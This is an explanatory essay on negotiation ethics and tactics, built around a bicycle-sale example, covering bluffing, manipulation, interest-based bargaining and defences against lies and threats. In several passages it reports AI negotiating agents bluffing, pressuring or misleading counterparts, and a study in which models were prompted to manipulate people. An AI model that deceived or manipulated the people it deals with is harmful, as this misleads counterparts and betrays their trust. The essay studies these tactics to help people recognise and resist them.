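# Negotiating with AI agents and resisting manipulation in dialogue

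## What is a negotiation, and when does a tactic become manipulative?

Negotiation is a dialogue in which two or more parties who want different things look for terms that each prefers to having no agreement. People negotiate over salaries, house prices, ceasefires and household chores. Some negotiators are now AI agents, software that makes and answers offers on behalf of a company or a person. Like human negotiators, these agents sometimes bluff, pressure the other side and mislead. The terms for describing such conduct come from negotiation theory and philosophy, and most of them predate AI agents.

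### Limits, alternatives and the range between them

Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. A repair shop has offered her $40 for it, so she won't sell it to anyone else for less. A man who wants the bicycle could buy a similar one from a dealer for $70, so he won't pay her more than that. Negotiators usually call the other party their counterpart.

If there is no deal, she will sell to the shop and he will go to the dealer. These are their BATNAs, or best alternatives to a negotiated agreement. A party's reservation value, also called a limit or a bottom line, is the worst terms that party would accept before preferring the BATNA. Hers is $40 and his is $70. The prices in between make up the zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both prefer to no deal. *Acceptable Lies in Contract Negotiations* (Jung, 2021) recounts that Roger Fisher and William Ury developed the term BATNA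 in their 1981 book, *Getting to Yes*, and that Howard Raiffa coined the name for the zone a year later.

At a price of p dollars, the seller is p − 40 dollars better off than with the shop, and the buyer is 70 − p dollars better off than with the dealer. These gains total $30 whatever p is, so the price only determines how the two divide that $30. At $55 they split it evenly. If her limit were above his, there would be no zone, and both would do best to walk away.

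Neither of them knows the other's limit, which makes room for tactics. Suppose the buyer falsely says, "I can get one for $45." If the seller believes him, she thinks the zone runs from $40 to $45, so $42.50 looks to her like an even split. At that price, the buyer pays $12.50 less than he would at $55, and the seller loses that amount. The shop still offers $40 and the dealer still charges $70, so the claim has changed only her estimate of his alternative. The lie can also backfire. If he had said $35, she would have sold to the shop, and the two of them would have lost the $30 they could have shared by trading.

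Haggling over the price alone is distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining covers several issues that the parties value differently, such as the price, the delivery date, or a lock that the seller no longer needs, so trades across them can leave both better off. Bargainers may still be tempted to mislead each other when there are more issues to trade. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* points out that even fairly cooperative bargainers invent demands they do not care about so that they can later trade them for something they want.

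### From honest argument to threats

The buyer's invented offer is one of many such tactics. Jung says the handbook she wrote with Peter Krebs lists 38 misleading ones, including the "missing person maneuver", in which a negotiator claims that the only colleague who could approve a concession is away. A much shorter list is enough here.

| Tactic | In the bicycle sale | How it works |
|---|---|---|
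| Honest argument | "This model usually sells for $50 to $60," which is true | Gives a reason that the counterpart can check |
| Withholding | The seller keeps quiet about moving abroad on Friday | Leaves a gap in what the buyer knows |
| Bluffing about one's limit | "I can't go above $45," from a buyer who would pay $70 | Creates a false belief about what one will accept |
| Misleading by true statements | "Someone wrote to me about it this morning" (to ask whether it was a child's bicycle) | Leads the listener from true words to a false belief |
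| Lying about facts | "The frame has never had a crack" | Creates a false belief about the goods or the world |
| False urgency | "I need an answer in ten minutes," when next week would do | Cuts the time for thinking and checking |
| Guilt | "I gave up my whole Saturday for this" | Makes refusal feel like a wrong |
| Flattery | "You clearly know bicycles, so you can see it's a fair price" | Makes doubt feel like giving up the compliment |
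| Threats | "Pay $60 or I'll tell your neighbours you're a cheat" | Attaches a cost to saying no |

The table runs from most to least honest, down to lying about facts. The tactics below that row work on feelings, time or fear, and how bad they are depends on how strongly they are used. A mild compliment is more innocent than a lie about a cracked frame, even though it sits lower in the table. Some warnings are also not threats in the sense used here. "If you can't do $45, I'll go to the dealer" only states a BATNA, and if it is true, it belongs with honest argument.

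### Why people forgive a bluff about a limit

Most people find some things on this list acceptable and others not, and some of what they accept is lying. *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, by Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska, reports how 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States judged nine lies from business negotiations. Respondents were asked whether each lie was immoral and whether the deceived party should have the right to cancel the contract. In one scenario (worded in the *Annex 1 Siegen questionnaire*), a buyer with a maximum of $700,000 says that $650,000 is his final offer and that he cannot go higher. Only 7% of the Americans and 7% of the Italians called this immoral, and it drew the least condemnation of the nine lies in every sample. In another scenario, a seller quotes performance figures for a machine that are about 20% better than it achieves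 in practice, and 85% of the German students condemned him.

People disagree more about an invented rival offer, like the buyer's $45 bicycle. *Bluffing in Business-to-Business Contract Negotiations* (Jung, 2019) reports earlier answers to this questionnaire about a seller who makes up a competing buyer. Of the American students, 71% called this immoral, as did 80% of the American lawyers but only 36% of the German professional negotiators. Jung suggests that the professionals judge generously because they sometimes bluff too. In all four samples of the later study, people were less harsh towards a buyer who cites a real rival offer but hides that it is for a worse machine with a later delivery date. That might be because part of his claim is true or because he is a buyer rather than a seller, and the scenarios do not separate the two.

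American legal ethics also treats limits as a special case. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But the official comment, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, adds that by convention, negotiators ordinarily do not take price estimates, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. A lawyer also generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, according to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, although a failure to act can sometimes amount to misrepresentation. German contract law is much stricter. Someone who signed because of a deliberate lie can usually cancel the contract, and that probably includes a lie about a limit, even though only 12% of the German students thought it should.

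A bluff about a limit may be different because experienced negotiators do not take such statements at face value. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) discusses a homeowner who would accept $80,000 but says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take. By standard definitions this is a lie, because he deliberately says something false in order to deceive. Carson nevertheless argues that this kind of bluffing typically is not lying. That could be so under David Nyberg's definition, quoted by Jung, which counts a false statement as a lie only when the listener "has a right to expect you mean what you say".

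Bluffing about a limit also does less harm than lying about the frame. A bluff about the buyer's limit cannot push the seller below her own, because she still knows what the shop will pay and will refuse anything under $40. At worst, she loses a share of the $30, or the deal itself. A lie about the frame can leave a buyer worse off than his BATNA. Because he can no longer tell what he is buying, he might pay $60 for a bicycle that he would not want at $20. Bluffing also protects the bluffer, since a negotiator who reveals a true limit to someone who hides theirs can expect to end up at that limit.

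In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood rejects this leniency. His example is a salesman, Zach, who tells a customer that others are interested and that his boss will not hear of a discount. Sherwood considers these claims lies because Zach knows they are false and makes them to put the customer at a disadvantage. The appeal to convention also covers only people who know the convention, so it doesn't excuse bluffing a first-time buyer who takes "my final offer" literally and never agreed to be bluffed.

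The survey answers suggest that convention matters more to people than harm does. "I can't go above $45" and "I can get one for $45" have the same effect on the price, and neither can push the seller below $40. If harm were the test, people should judge the two about equally. Yet respondents in the American sample condemned the seller's invented rival about as much as false performance figures, and hardly condemned the buyer's false limit. People seem to expect posturing about intentions but trust claims about the outside world.

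### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Negotiation ethics has mostly been about lies. The philosophy of manipulation is more useful for understanding guilt, flattery and pressure, which need not involve any false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation into three families, none of which easily accounts for every entry in the table.

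Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target does not notice the influence. This fits a seller who steers attention away from a bicycle's worn chain, but not a guilt trip, which is hard to miss. Widening the idea to every influence that is not a reason would include far too much, such as wearing a good suit to an interview or polishing a bicycle before photographing it. Others see manipulation as trickery that puts someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that does not suit the occasion. This clearly covers false urgency but fits nagging less well, because a person who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false. A third account defines manipulation as pressure that falls between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably hold out. This explains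 nagging well but is little help with quiet deceit.

Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Critics object that this doesn't explain what the two methods have in common. That hardly matters for sorting tactics, and recent work on AI defines manipulation in terms close to Rudinow's second method. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and contrasts it with persuasion by reasons that a person can consciously weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which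 bypasses that scrutiny. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

It is clearer to treat deception and manipulation separately. Deception uses a lie, an omission or a misleading truth to make someone believe something the deceiver knows, or has reason to think, is false. The victim may still reason well from that belief, as the bicycle seller does when she accepts $42.50. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning or emotions instead of giving them reasons, and it can work on someone who has all the facts. A false deadline is both, because it is a lie and also a way to stop the other person from thinking. Coercion changes the target's options, so that after a serious threat they can no longer refuse without consequences.

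By these definitions, bluffing about one's limit is deception, even if people readily forgive it. Most philosophers think manipulation is usually but not always wrong, and trickery in games is a standard example of harmless manipulation. It remains an open question how much of a given negotiation both sides understand to be a game.

### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, and then on examples and feedback so that it answers questions and follows instructions. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps. A negotiating agent does this by making and answering offers, and the person or organisation it negotiates for is its principal.

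Much of the agent's goal comes from a prompt, which is a set of plain-language instructions. The bicycle seller might write: "You are selling a used bicycle. Accept no less than $40. Get the highest price you can." The software puts these lines ahead of the conversation, where the buyer normally cannot see them. Each time the buyer writes, the model receives the instructions and the whole conversation so far, then produces the next message. The text it works from therefore always states the seller's reservation value. Other software may let the model look up prices, send an email or take a payment. The instruction to get the highest price does not rule out any row of the table. Whether the agent bluffs or invents a rival buyer depends on its training and on whatever else the seller wrote.

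Akbulut and colleagues used prompts this way in their experiments. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics on the person it was talking to. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, it is unclear whether software can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers: dropping the requirement, saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blaming designers who took too little care. The philosopher Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether an influence shows the target any real reasons. A system that optimises for sales could fit that description without intending anything. Akbulut and colleagues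 leave the question open. They count manipulative tactics in the model's messages and separately measure whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. This is enough for the person dealing with the system, because a false deadline does a buyer the same harm whether or not it was intended.

AI agents can take part in negotiations in three ways. A person may bargain against an AI, as when a customer haggles with a shop's agent. Two agents may bargain with each other, each for its own principal, while the people see only the result. Or an AI may advise a person who is bargaining, by suggesting offers, drafting replies or commenting on what the counterpart has said.

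## How does interest-based negotiation work, and what happens when only one side uses it?

The best-known advice on negotiation comes from *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 book in which Roger Fisher and William Ury also introduced the BATNA. It had sold 15 million copies by 2022, according to Ury. Fisher and Ury developed their method at the Harvard Negotiation Project and called it principled negotiation, though many people now call it interest-based negotiation. They told readers that one side could "change the game" alone, even if the other had not read the book. Critics soon doubted this, because a less scrupulous counterpart can exploit someone who bargains openly.

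### The method, applied to the bicycle

In ordinary haggling, each side states a position and makes gradual concessions. The seller asks $60 for a bicycle, the buyer offers $50, and they move towards $55. Fisher and Ury thought this wasted time, damaged relationships and produced poor agreements. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010), a chapter of a law school casebook, sums up the alternative in five pieces of advice.

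One principle of interest-based negotiation is to separate the people from the problem. If the buyer calls the seller's $60 price ridiculous, she may hear an insult and stop thinking about the price. The buyer can instead repeat her view back to her: "You've just replaced the tyres, so you think it's worth more than most." This shows that he understood her without conceding anything.

Negotiators should also look for the interests behind positions. A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason they want it. Negotiators can find interests by asking why, out of curiosity and not as a challenge. Suppose the seller asks the buyer why he needs a bicycle, and he explains that he starts a new job on Monday and has no car. Delivery this week is worth $20 to him. She owns a van, so dropping the bicycle off would cost her only $5 in fuel and time. The dealer does not deliver, and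 the repair shop would pick the bicycle up from her, so the delivery option changes neither side's BATNA.

At a price of p dollars including delivery, the seller gains p − 40 − 5 = p − 45 dollars, and the buyer gains 70 + 20 − p = 90 − p dollars. Together they gain $45 instead of $30, because delivery is worth $15 more to him than it costs her. If they split this evenly, he pays $67.50 and each gains $22.50, compared with $15 each from an even split without delivery. Two people arguing over $50 or $60 would probably never think of $67.50, but both would prefer $67.50 with delivery to either of those prices without it.

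The third piece of advice is to invent options before choosing among them. Fisher and Ury's most famous example is the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had occupied in 1967 and Egypt wanted back. Negotiators redrew the boundary for years, but every line gave land to one country by taking it from the other. Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty and Israel mainly wanted security, so a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag could give each what it valued most. Different expectations can be as useful as different priorities. David Lax and James Sebenius describe a singer who expected to fill a concert hall and a hall owner who expected to sell half the seats. They could not agree on a fixed fee, but they could agree on a smaller fee plus a share of the ticket receipts, because the singer expected that share to be worth more than the owner did.

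However many trades the parties find, they still have to agree on a price. Fisher and Ury recommend basing it on objective criteria, which are standards that neither side controls, such as market prices or precedent. If an item usually sells for $50 to $60 and a courier would charge $12 to deliver it, the buyer and seller might settle on $55 plus $12 for delivery.

Finally, negotiators should know their BATNA, and improve it if they can, before they start talking. A buyer who never checked the dealer's price might pay $95 with delivery, which leaves him $5 worse off than with no deal. He might also turn down a good offer of $67.

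### Why people miss good trades

Real negotiators see only their own numbers, so a trade like the one over delivery is harder for them to spot than it is for someone who can see both sides'. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie report two studies in which most people entered a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. A seller who thinks this way treats a request for delivery as one more thing to resist. Yang and Nyarko (2026) write in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that this view tends to persist even as negotiators learn that they value some issues differently or want the same thing.

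People can miss a gain even when they want the same thing. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both like to settle in cash today. The seller assumes that the buyer needs time to find the money, so she offers to wait a week if he pays a little more. The buyer assumes that she prefers a bank transfer, so he accepts. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) calls this the lose-lose effect and reviews 32 experiments on it. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary of that review, the parties failed to get an outcome that both preferred in one in five agreements. Thompson and Hrebec note that some people settled for less even after realising that their interests were compatible, so misunderstanding explains only part of the effect.

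Talking about interests helps negotiators reach better deals. Yang and Nyarko cite bargaining experiments by Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis (1975) as evidence that exchanging information can raise joint gains, while purely distributive tactics tend to lower them. But a good deal can still be hard to find, because ten issues with five ways to settle each produce 9,765,625 possible agreements, too many for a person to compare mentally.

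The experiments support Fisher and Ury's diagnosis better than their whole method. They show that people overlook trades and that information helps uncover them, but not that someone who supplies the information will get a fair share of the result.

### When the counterpart attacks or plays tricks

Fisher and Ury expected their readers to meet people who would rather haggle, and some who would behave worse. The main response they recommend is negotiation jujitsu, named after the martial art of turning an opponent's force aside instead of meeting it. The *Getting to Yes* page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes this as refusing to react and steering the other side's resistance towards interests, options and independent standards.

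Suppose the seller says, "Sixty dollars, and stop wasting my time." She will defend the price if the buyer calls it absurd, and attack his $50 offer if he justifies it. So he asks how she arrived at $60. He could also ask what she thinks is wrong with $50, which turns her criticism into information about what she needs. Then he stops talking, because people tend to find silence uncomfortable and fill it. If she replies that a similar bicycle sold for $60 online, they have a claim that both can check.

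If this fails, the parties can ask a third person to use the one-text procedure. For example, a neighbour asks each of them what matters to them and writes a rough draft of a deal. She asks both parties to criticise the draft, but not yet to accept it. She revises it and asks for more criticism until she can't improve it any further, then asks both for a yes or a no. Criticising a draft is easier than making a concession, and neither party has to show the other how much they would concede. The United States used this procedure between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, and went through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

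Fisher and Ury advise responding to tricks more directly, by recognising the tactic, raising it openly, and questioning whether it is a sensible way to negotiate. In effect, the parties pause their negotiation over the bicycle to briefly negotiate the rules. When the seller demands an answer in ten minutes, the buyer might say, "Is someone else coming, or is that to hurry me up? I'd like until this evening, and you can take as long over my offers." The rule he proposes applies to both of them, so it is hard to call unfair. He asks about the deadline because it could be real, and an accusation would insult an honest seller.

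Naming a tactic works best when the tactic has to stay hidden. A false deadline loses most of its force once the buyer suspects it. Naming a threat does less, because a threat works even on someone who understands it perfectly. Fisher and Ury's own example of failing to deal with dirty tricks is Neville Chamberlain's negotiation with Adolf Hitler at Munich in 1938, but it is hard to see how a frank talk about the rules would have restrained Hitler.

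Ury returned to difficult counterparts in *Getting Past No* (1991), which sets out five steps:

- Go to the balcony. Pause and look at the exchange as if from above, so that anger or fear does not choose the reply.
- Step to their side. Listen, acknowledge the other person's point and agree wherever that is honestly possible, which they will not be expecting.
- Reframe. Treat a demand as one possible answer to a shared problem, and ask about the problem. "Sixty dollars or nothing" becomes "What would make it worth $60?"
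- Build a golden bridge. Make it easy to agree, for instance by using the other person's ideas and letting them back down without embarrassment.
- Use power to educate. Explain what will happen without a deal, as a warning and not a threat, and keep the offer open. The buyer can say that he will go to the dealer tomorrow, and that $55 still stands until then.

This advice helps a negotiator stay calm and keep talking. It works only if the other side wants something that only a deal can provide, and it doesn't help the negotiator detect a lie told pleasantly. A rude seller is in some ways less of a problem than a charming one who asks good questions and learns a lot about the buyer's week without revealing anything about her own.

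### The negotiator's dilemma

Lax and Sebenius described this problem, which they call the negotiator's dilemma, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). It remains the strongest objection to using the method alone. Negotiators have to reveal what they care about to create value, but hiding it helps them claim value. They cannot simply create value first and claim it afterwards, because the other side will still know what they revealed.

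Interest-based negotiation can go wrong when only one side uses it. For example, a negotiator says she could accept one term in return for a good result on another, and her counterpart replies that he is glad the first is settled and would now like to discuss the second. One side can also exploit a shared preference. A divorcing couple may both want the children to live with their mother, until the father suddenly claims to have strong parental instincts and offers to let the children live with her in exchange for lower alimony.

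The bicycle sale can illustrate Lax and Sebenius's argument with numbers. Suppose each party chooses to be open or guarded. If both are open, they find the delivery trade and split the gains evenly, with a price of $67.50. If both are guarded, delivery never comes up, and the buyer collects the bicycle for $55. If only the buyer is open, he admits that delivery would make the bicycle worth $90 to him, and the seller holds out for $80. If only the seller is open, she reveals the shop's $40 and her $5 delivery cost, and the buyer gets the bicycle delivered for $55.

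| | Seller open | Seller guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer open** | Buyer gains $22.50, seller $22.50 | Buyer gains $10, seller $35 |
| **Buyer guarded** | Buyer gains $35, seller $10 | Buyer gains $15, seller $15 |

If the seller is open, the buyer gains $35 by being guarded and $22.50 by being open. If the seller is guarded, the buyer gains $15 by being guarded and $10 by being open. Being guarded is better for the buyer either way, and the same holds for the seller, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Two people who each reason correctly therefore end up with $15 apiece, although they would have gained $22.50 each if both had been open. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor offers two suspects leniency for confessing. As a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains, each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both would do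 better if neither confessed than if both did.

People seem to hold back information for this reason. Yang and Nyarko describe a 2020 study by Sander Onderstal and Yang of an auction in which suppliers competed for a contract. The suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best, which was also the cheapest for them to serve. If they recommended it before the auction, competition would push the price down, but a winner who recommended it afterwards could keep the savings. 42% of bidders recommended it beforehand, compared with 94% of winners afterwards. A post-settlement settlement, in which a neutral party suggests improvements once there is a deal, uses the same change in incentives.

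The table makes guarding look a little safer than it is, because it assumes that one open party is enough to find the delivery trade. A guarded seller who wants more money might claim that delivery would cost her $25. The buyer, for whom it is worth only $20, would then drop the idea, and she would miss the extra gain. Lax and Sebenius also point out that people who exaggerate how much they give up in a concession hide the trades that would benefit them.

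The open party's losses are limited, just as they are when a counterpart bluffs. A buyer who knows his BATNA will still refuse any worse deal, so the most he can lose by being open is his share of the gains.

### Repeated dealings and partial disclosure

The dilemma changes when the parties expect to meet again. Suppose the seller restores bicycles, the buyer needs more of them for a club, and both will stay guarded from then on if either exploits the other once. Exploiting an open counterpart brings in $35 instead of $22.50, a single gain of $12.50, but each later deal then brings in $15 instead of $22.50, a loss of $7.50. Exploitation stops paying once the exploiter can expect about 1.7 further deals (12.5 ÷ 7.5). If the chance of another deal after each one is always d, the expected number of further deals is d ÷ (1 − d), so openness can last when d is at least 62.5%. Openness is less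 secure when both parties know which deal will be the last. With no later deals at risk, neither has a reason to be open in that one, which removes the reason to be open in the one before, and so on back to the first.

A more forgiving strategy is tit-for-tat, which means being open in the first deal and then copying whatever the counterpart did last time. According to other teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, it never did better than tie a match, but it collected the most points overall because it induced cooperation. With the bicycle numbers it would be slightly too forgiving. Someone who exploits the other party once and is open the next time gains $12.50 in the first deal, then loses the same amount in the second, when the other party copies the exploitation and leaves them with $10 instead of $22.50. Exploiting is therefore profitable on average if there is any chance that the second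 deal won't happen.

People on the same side of a negotiation may disagree about whether it is a one-time encounter or one of many. The legal scholar Robert Condlin observed that clients tend to see a lawsuit as a single event, while their lawyers expect to face each other again. A client may therefore want the lawyer to exploit a trusting opponent, which would hurt the lawyer's reputation rather than the client's.

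A buyer who will never see the seller again can also choose to be open about only some things. The legal scholar Gerald Wetlaufer argued in 1996 that the chance of joint gains gives people a reason to be truthful about how much they care about each issue, but no reason at all to be truthful about their reservation value. The buyer can say that delivery matters to him without adding that he would pay $90. He could also offer the seller a choice between $55 if he collects the bicycle and $65 if she delivers it this week. She gains $15 if he collects it and $20 if she delivers it, so she should choose delivery, which gives him $25. He has revealed only that delivery is probably worth at least $10 to him. She might ask for $75 instead, but the risk is much smaller than if he had announced his limit.

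Disclosing information in small steps can also make one negotiation work somewhat like a series of them. The buyer mentions his new job and waits to see whether the seller tells him anything useful in return. If she does, he tells her more. If she only uses it to raise her price, he has learned that she exploits what he shares, and most of his information is still private. At the last step, each side is still tempted to take information without giving any, but there may be little left to gain by then.

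Opening up first can be worthwhile even if the other side does not always reciprocate. Suppose the seller will stay guarded if the buyer does, but might answer openness with openness. The buyer gains $15 by staying guarded. If he opens up, he gains $22.50 when she reciprocates and $10 when she does not, so he comes out ahead on average if she reciprocates more than 40% of the time. A purely self-interested seller in a single deal would never reciprocate, because she would gain $35 by staying guarded and only $22.50 by opening up. The buyer is therefore relying on her conscience, her concern for her reputation or her liking for him.

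### James White's criticism and Fisher's reply

James White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected to *Getting to Yes* in a 1984 review, which Folberg and colleagues reprint alongside Fisher's reply. White accepted that many negotiators are bad at finding joint gains. But he complained that Fisher and Ury wrote as though a clever negotiator could turn any conflict into joint problem solving, when the hardest part of nearly every negotiation is deciding who gets more. They said almost nothing about how high to open or how fast to concede, although there was evidence that both affect the result.

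White was especially scornful of objective criteria. He argued that any competent negotiator can find a principle to support the number they already want, and that a good plaintiff's lawyer can make a million-dollar injury claim look like the result of a simple calculation. The bicycle sale has the same problem, since the seller can point to the dealer's $70 and the buyer to the repair shop's $40, and both are real market prices.

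Fisher answered that White was describing how people negotiate, while he was trying to say how they should. Even when the parties want opposite things, he argued, they share an interest in settling the matter quickly and without a fight, so finding a good process matters more than who gets the last dollar. *Getting to Yes* gives the example of one child cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece, which spares them from having to agree on how much each deserves.

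This is a good answer when both parties want a fair procedure. It is weaker when one expects to do better by haggling, because that person has no reason to accept the procedure, and the choice of a standard can itself become a fight over money. Fisher later conceded, in a 1985 reply to another critic, William McCarthy, that the book "probably overstates the case against positional bargaining".

White also accused Fisher and Ury of ignoring the wide range of conduct between full disclosure and deliberate deception. He thought part of a negotiator's job is to mislead the other side, at least passively, about the terms the negotiator would accept. His accusation overstates the disagreement, since Fisher and Ury say good faith does not require full disclosure. All three would let the bicycle seller keep quiet about the shop's $40. They differ more over whether she may encourage the buyer to believe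 it is $55.

Neither man had much evidence about how open negotiators fare against tough ones in practice, partly because most negotiations are private. Folberg and colleagues describe two surveys, more than 20 years apart, that asked lawyers about their recent opponents. About two-thirds of those opponents counted as cooperative, and the cooperative lawyers were much more likely than the adversarial ones to be rated effective. The most successful cooperative lawyers kept their clients' interests in mind and limited how far they would cooperate. These findings are encouraging for Fisher, but the ratings came from opposing lawyers, who can think highly of someone who gives them too much.

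## What else can a negotiator do about lies, threats and pressure?

Interest-based negotiation does little against a pleasantly told lie or a serious threat, and researchers and practitioners have proposed other methods. Some rely on the counterpart feeling guilty or nervous, while others change what the counterpart stands to gain. The first kind should work less well on an AI agent, which does not tire or feel embarrassed and may have no reputation to lose. This is an inference, because most of the experiments involved only people.

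### Direct questions

A negotiator can ask directly about defects, which people often don't mention until asked. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault. The simulation comes from *Curtailing Deception* (1999), in which Schweitzer and Croson found that direct questions sharply reduced lies of omission but may have increased outright lies. When asked, a seller who would have said nothing has to admit the fault or make something up.

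The wording of a question can greatly affect whether the other side admits a problem. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) had 219 people sell a used iPod that had twice frozen and lost all its music. The sellers earned 5% of the price, so they had a reason to hide the problem. When the buyer asked, "What can you tell me about it?", 8% admitted it, compared with 61% for "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and 89% for "What problems does it have?"

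The sellers also rated the buyer who assumed a problem as better informed and more assertive, which may be why they were more honest with that buyer. But they gave these ratings after answering, so it isn't certain that these impressions came first. In a face-to-face experiment by the same researchers, every hiring manager who was asked "how many major complaints" there had been acknowledged some, and they thought no worse of the candidate for asking. But in another of the experiments, people thought less of someone who asked assertively about an uncommon kind of misconduct.

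A counterpart can also mislead by answering a direct question truthfully, which Rogers and colleagues call paltering. They had 80 students each sell a piece of land to a research assistant posing as a buyer. The land was worth much more for commercial use, which the buyer intended, and the students asked about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others said, "We have only ever developed residential property before," which was true. On average, the students would accept $53.6 million from an honest buyer, $45.2 million from a liar and $46.5 million from a palterer. When the students learned the truth, they lost about as much trust in the palterer as in the liar.

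Paltering seems to be common. Of 184 executives surveyed for the same paper, 52% said they did it in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of outright lies. The survey deserves some caution because Harvard concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Three of her co-authors say on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she helped collect the survey data, but not the data from the land sale.

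Paltering works only if the listener doesn't notice that the question hasn't been answered. If a bicycle buyer asks whether the frame has ever cracked and the seller replies that she rode it to work all last week, he should ask again and wait for a yes or a no. Repeating the question should be easier with an AI agent, which has no feelings to hurt. The agent's answers may also be useful. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers truthfully revealed which of two kinds of buyer they were, directly or by implication, in about half of their turns. But a buyer should still check an AI agent's answers, because shame will not stop it from lying, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a model to get better deals made it less honest.

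### Contingent terms

A buyer can't check some claims until after the sale. Suppose the bicycle has an electric motor and the seller says the old battery is fine. The buyer can offer her either $55 with no refund, or $60 if she agrees to refund $20 should the battery fail within three months.

The offer with the refund is worth 60 − 20q dollars to a seller who thinks the battery will fail with probability q. If q is 0.1, it is worth $58 and she should prefer it to the flat $55, but if q is 0.8, it is worth only $44 and she should take the flat price. The offers are worth the same at q = 0.25, so a seller who chooses the refund probably thinks the risk is below one in four.

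Negotiators call this a contingent contract. The singer who took a share of the ticket receipts had one too, although in that case the two sides honestly disagreed about the future. Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* argues that people who make truthful promises should be happy to take such a bet, but an honest seller might still refuse because she needs to know how much money she will have, or because she worries that the buyer will mistreat the battery and then claim the refund.

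A dishonest seller might also realize that choosing the flat price would reveal that the battery is bad. If she thinks the buyer would then withdraw that offer, she may accept the refund instead, since $44 is still more than the repair shop would pay. Her choice then doesn't expose the bad battery, but she now bears $16 of the expected loss.

The method works only for claims that later events will prove true or false. It can test "the battery is fine" but not "someone else offered me $65 this morning". The buyer also has to be able to collect the refund, so if the seller is moving abroad on Friday, a neighbour should hold the $20.

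Contingent terms should hold up better than most methods against an AI agent, because they depend on money, not guilt. But the buyer may learn less from the agent's choice. An agent instructed to get the highest price might pick $60 because it is more than $55, without considering the battery. The refund would still protect the buyer, as long as the agent's principal has to pay it.

### Interests, rights and power

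A refund clause doesn't help when the seller says, "Pay $60 or I'll tell your neighbours you're a cheat." In *Getting Disputes Resolved* (1988), William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg distinguish three ways of settling a dispute. The parties can reconcile their interests, work out who is right under a law, contract or other standard, or find out who is more powerful. Westbrook's *The Problems with Process Bias* (1989) summarises their main claim, which is that reconciling interests generally costs less and achieves more than deciding who is right, and that deciding who is right does better than deciding who is more powerful. Ury, Brett and Goldberg therefore recommend starting with interests, holding in reserve an inexpensive way to decide rights or power, and building in routes back to negotiation, such as cooling-off periods.

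Their best evidence comes from Caney Creek, a coal mine in eastern Kentucky. Miners there had walked out without the union's approval 27 times in two years, and 115 of them had spent a night in jail. After Ury and his colleagues redesigned how the mine handled disputes, strikes fell to about the industry norm and the company stopped going to court. Westbrook doubts that the redesign alone caused the improvement. Ury had spent three days underground with the miners and gone fishing with the local union president, and a less likeable adviser might have failed with the same plan. Westbrook also asks whether a system based on rights might be better when one party is unscrupulous or much weaker than the other.

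People usually respond to a threat or other power move with one of their own, and such exchanges rarely end well, according to *Rehearsal* (2023), which describes an AI system for practising conflict resolution. In the two-person bargaining game in *The Face of Bargaining*, players had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats, and somewhat less when only one could. They earned the most when neither could. The results may depend on the game, since in another experiment, pairs who could exchange threats earned more than pairs who could send no messages.

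*Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) found that negotiators move back and forth between interests, rights and power. When they kept answering rights with rights and power with power, the outcome tended to be one-sided. Negotiators therefore need a way to resist a threat without prolonging the fight, such as asserting a right once and immediately returning to interests. The buyer could say, "That would be a lie, and I'd take it further. But I still want the bicycle, so what would make $55 work for you?" If he only asks the question, the seller may conclude that making threats has no consequences.

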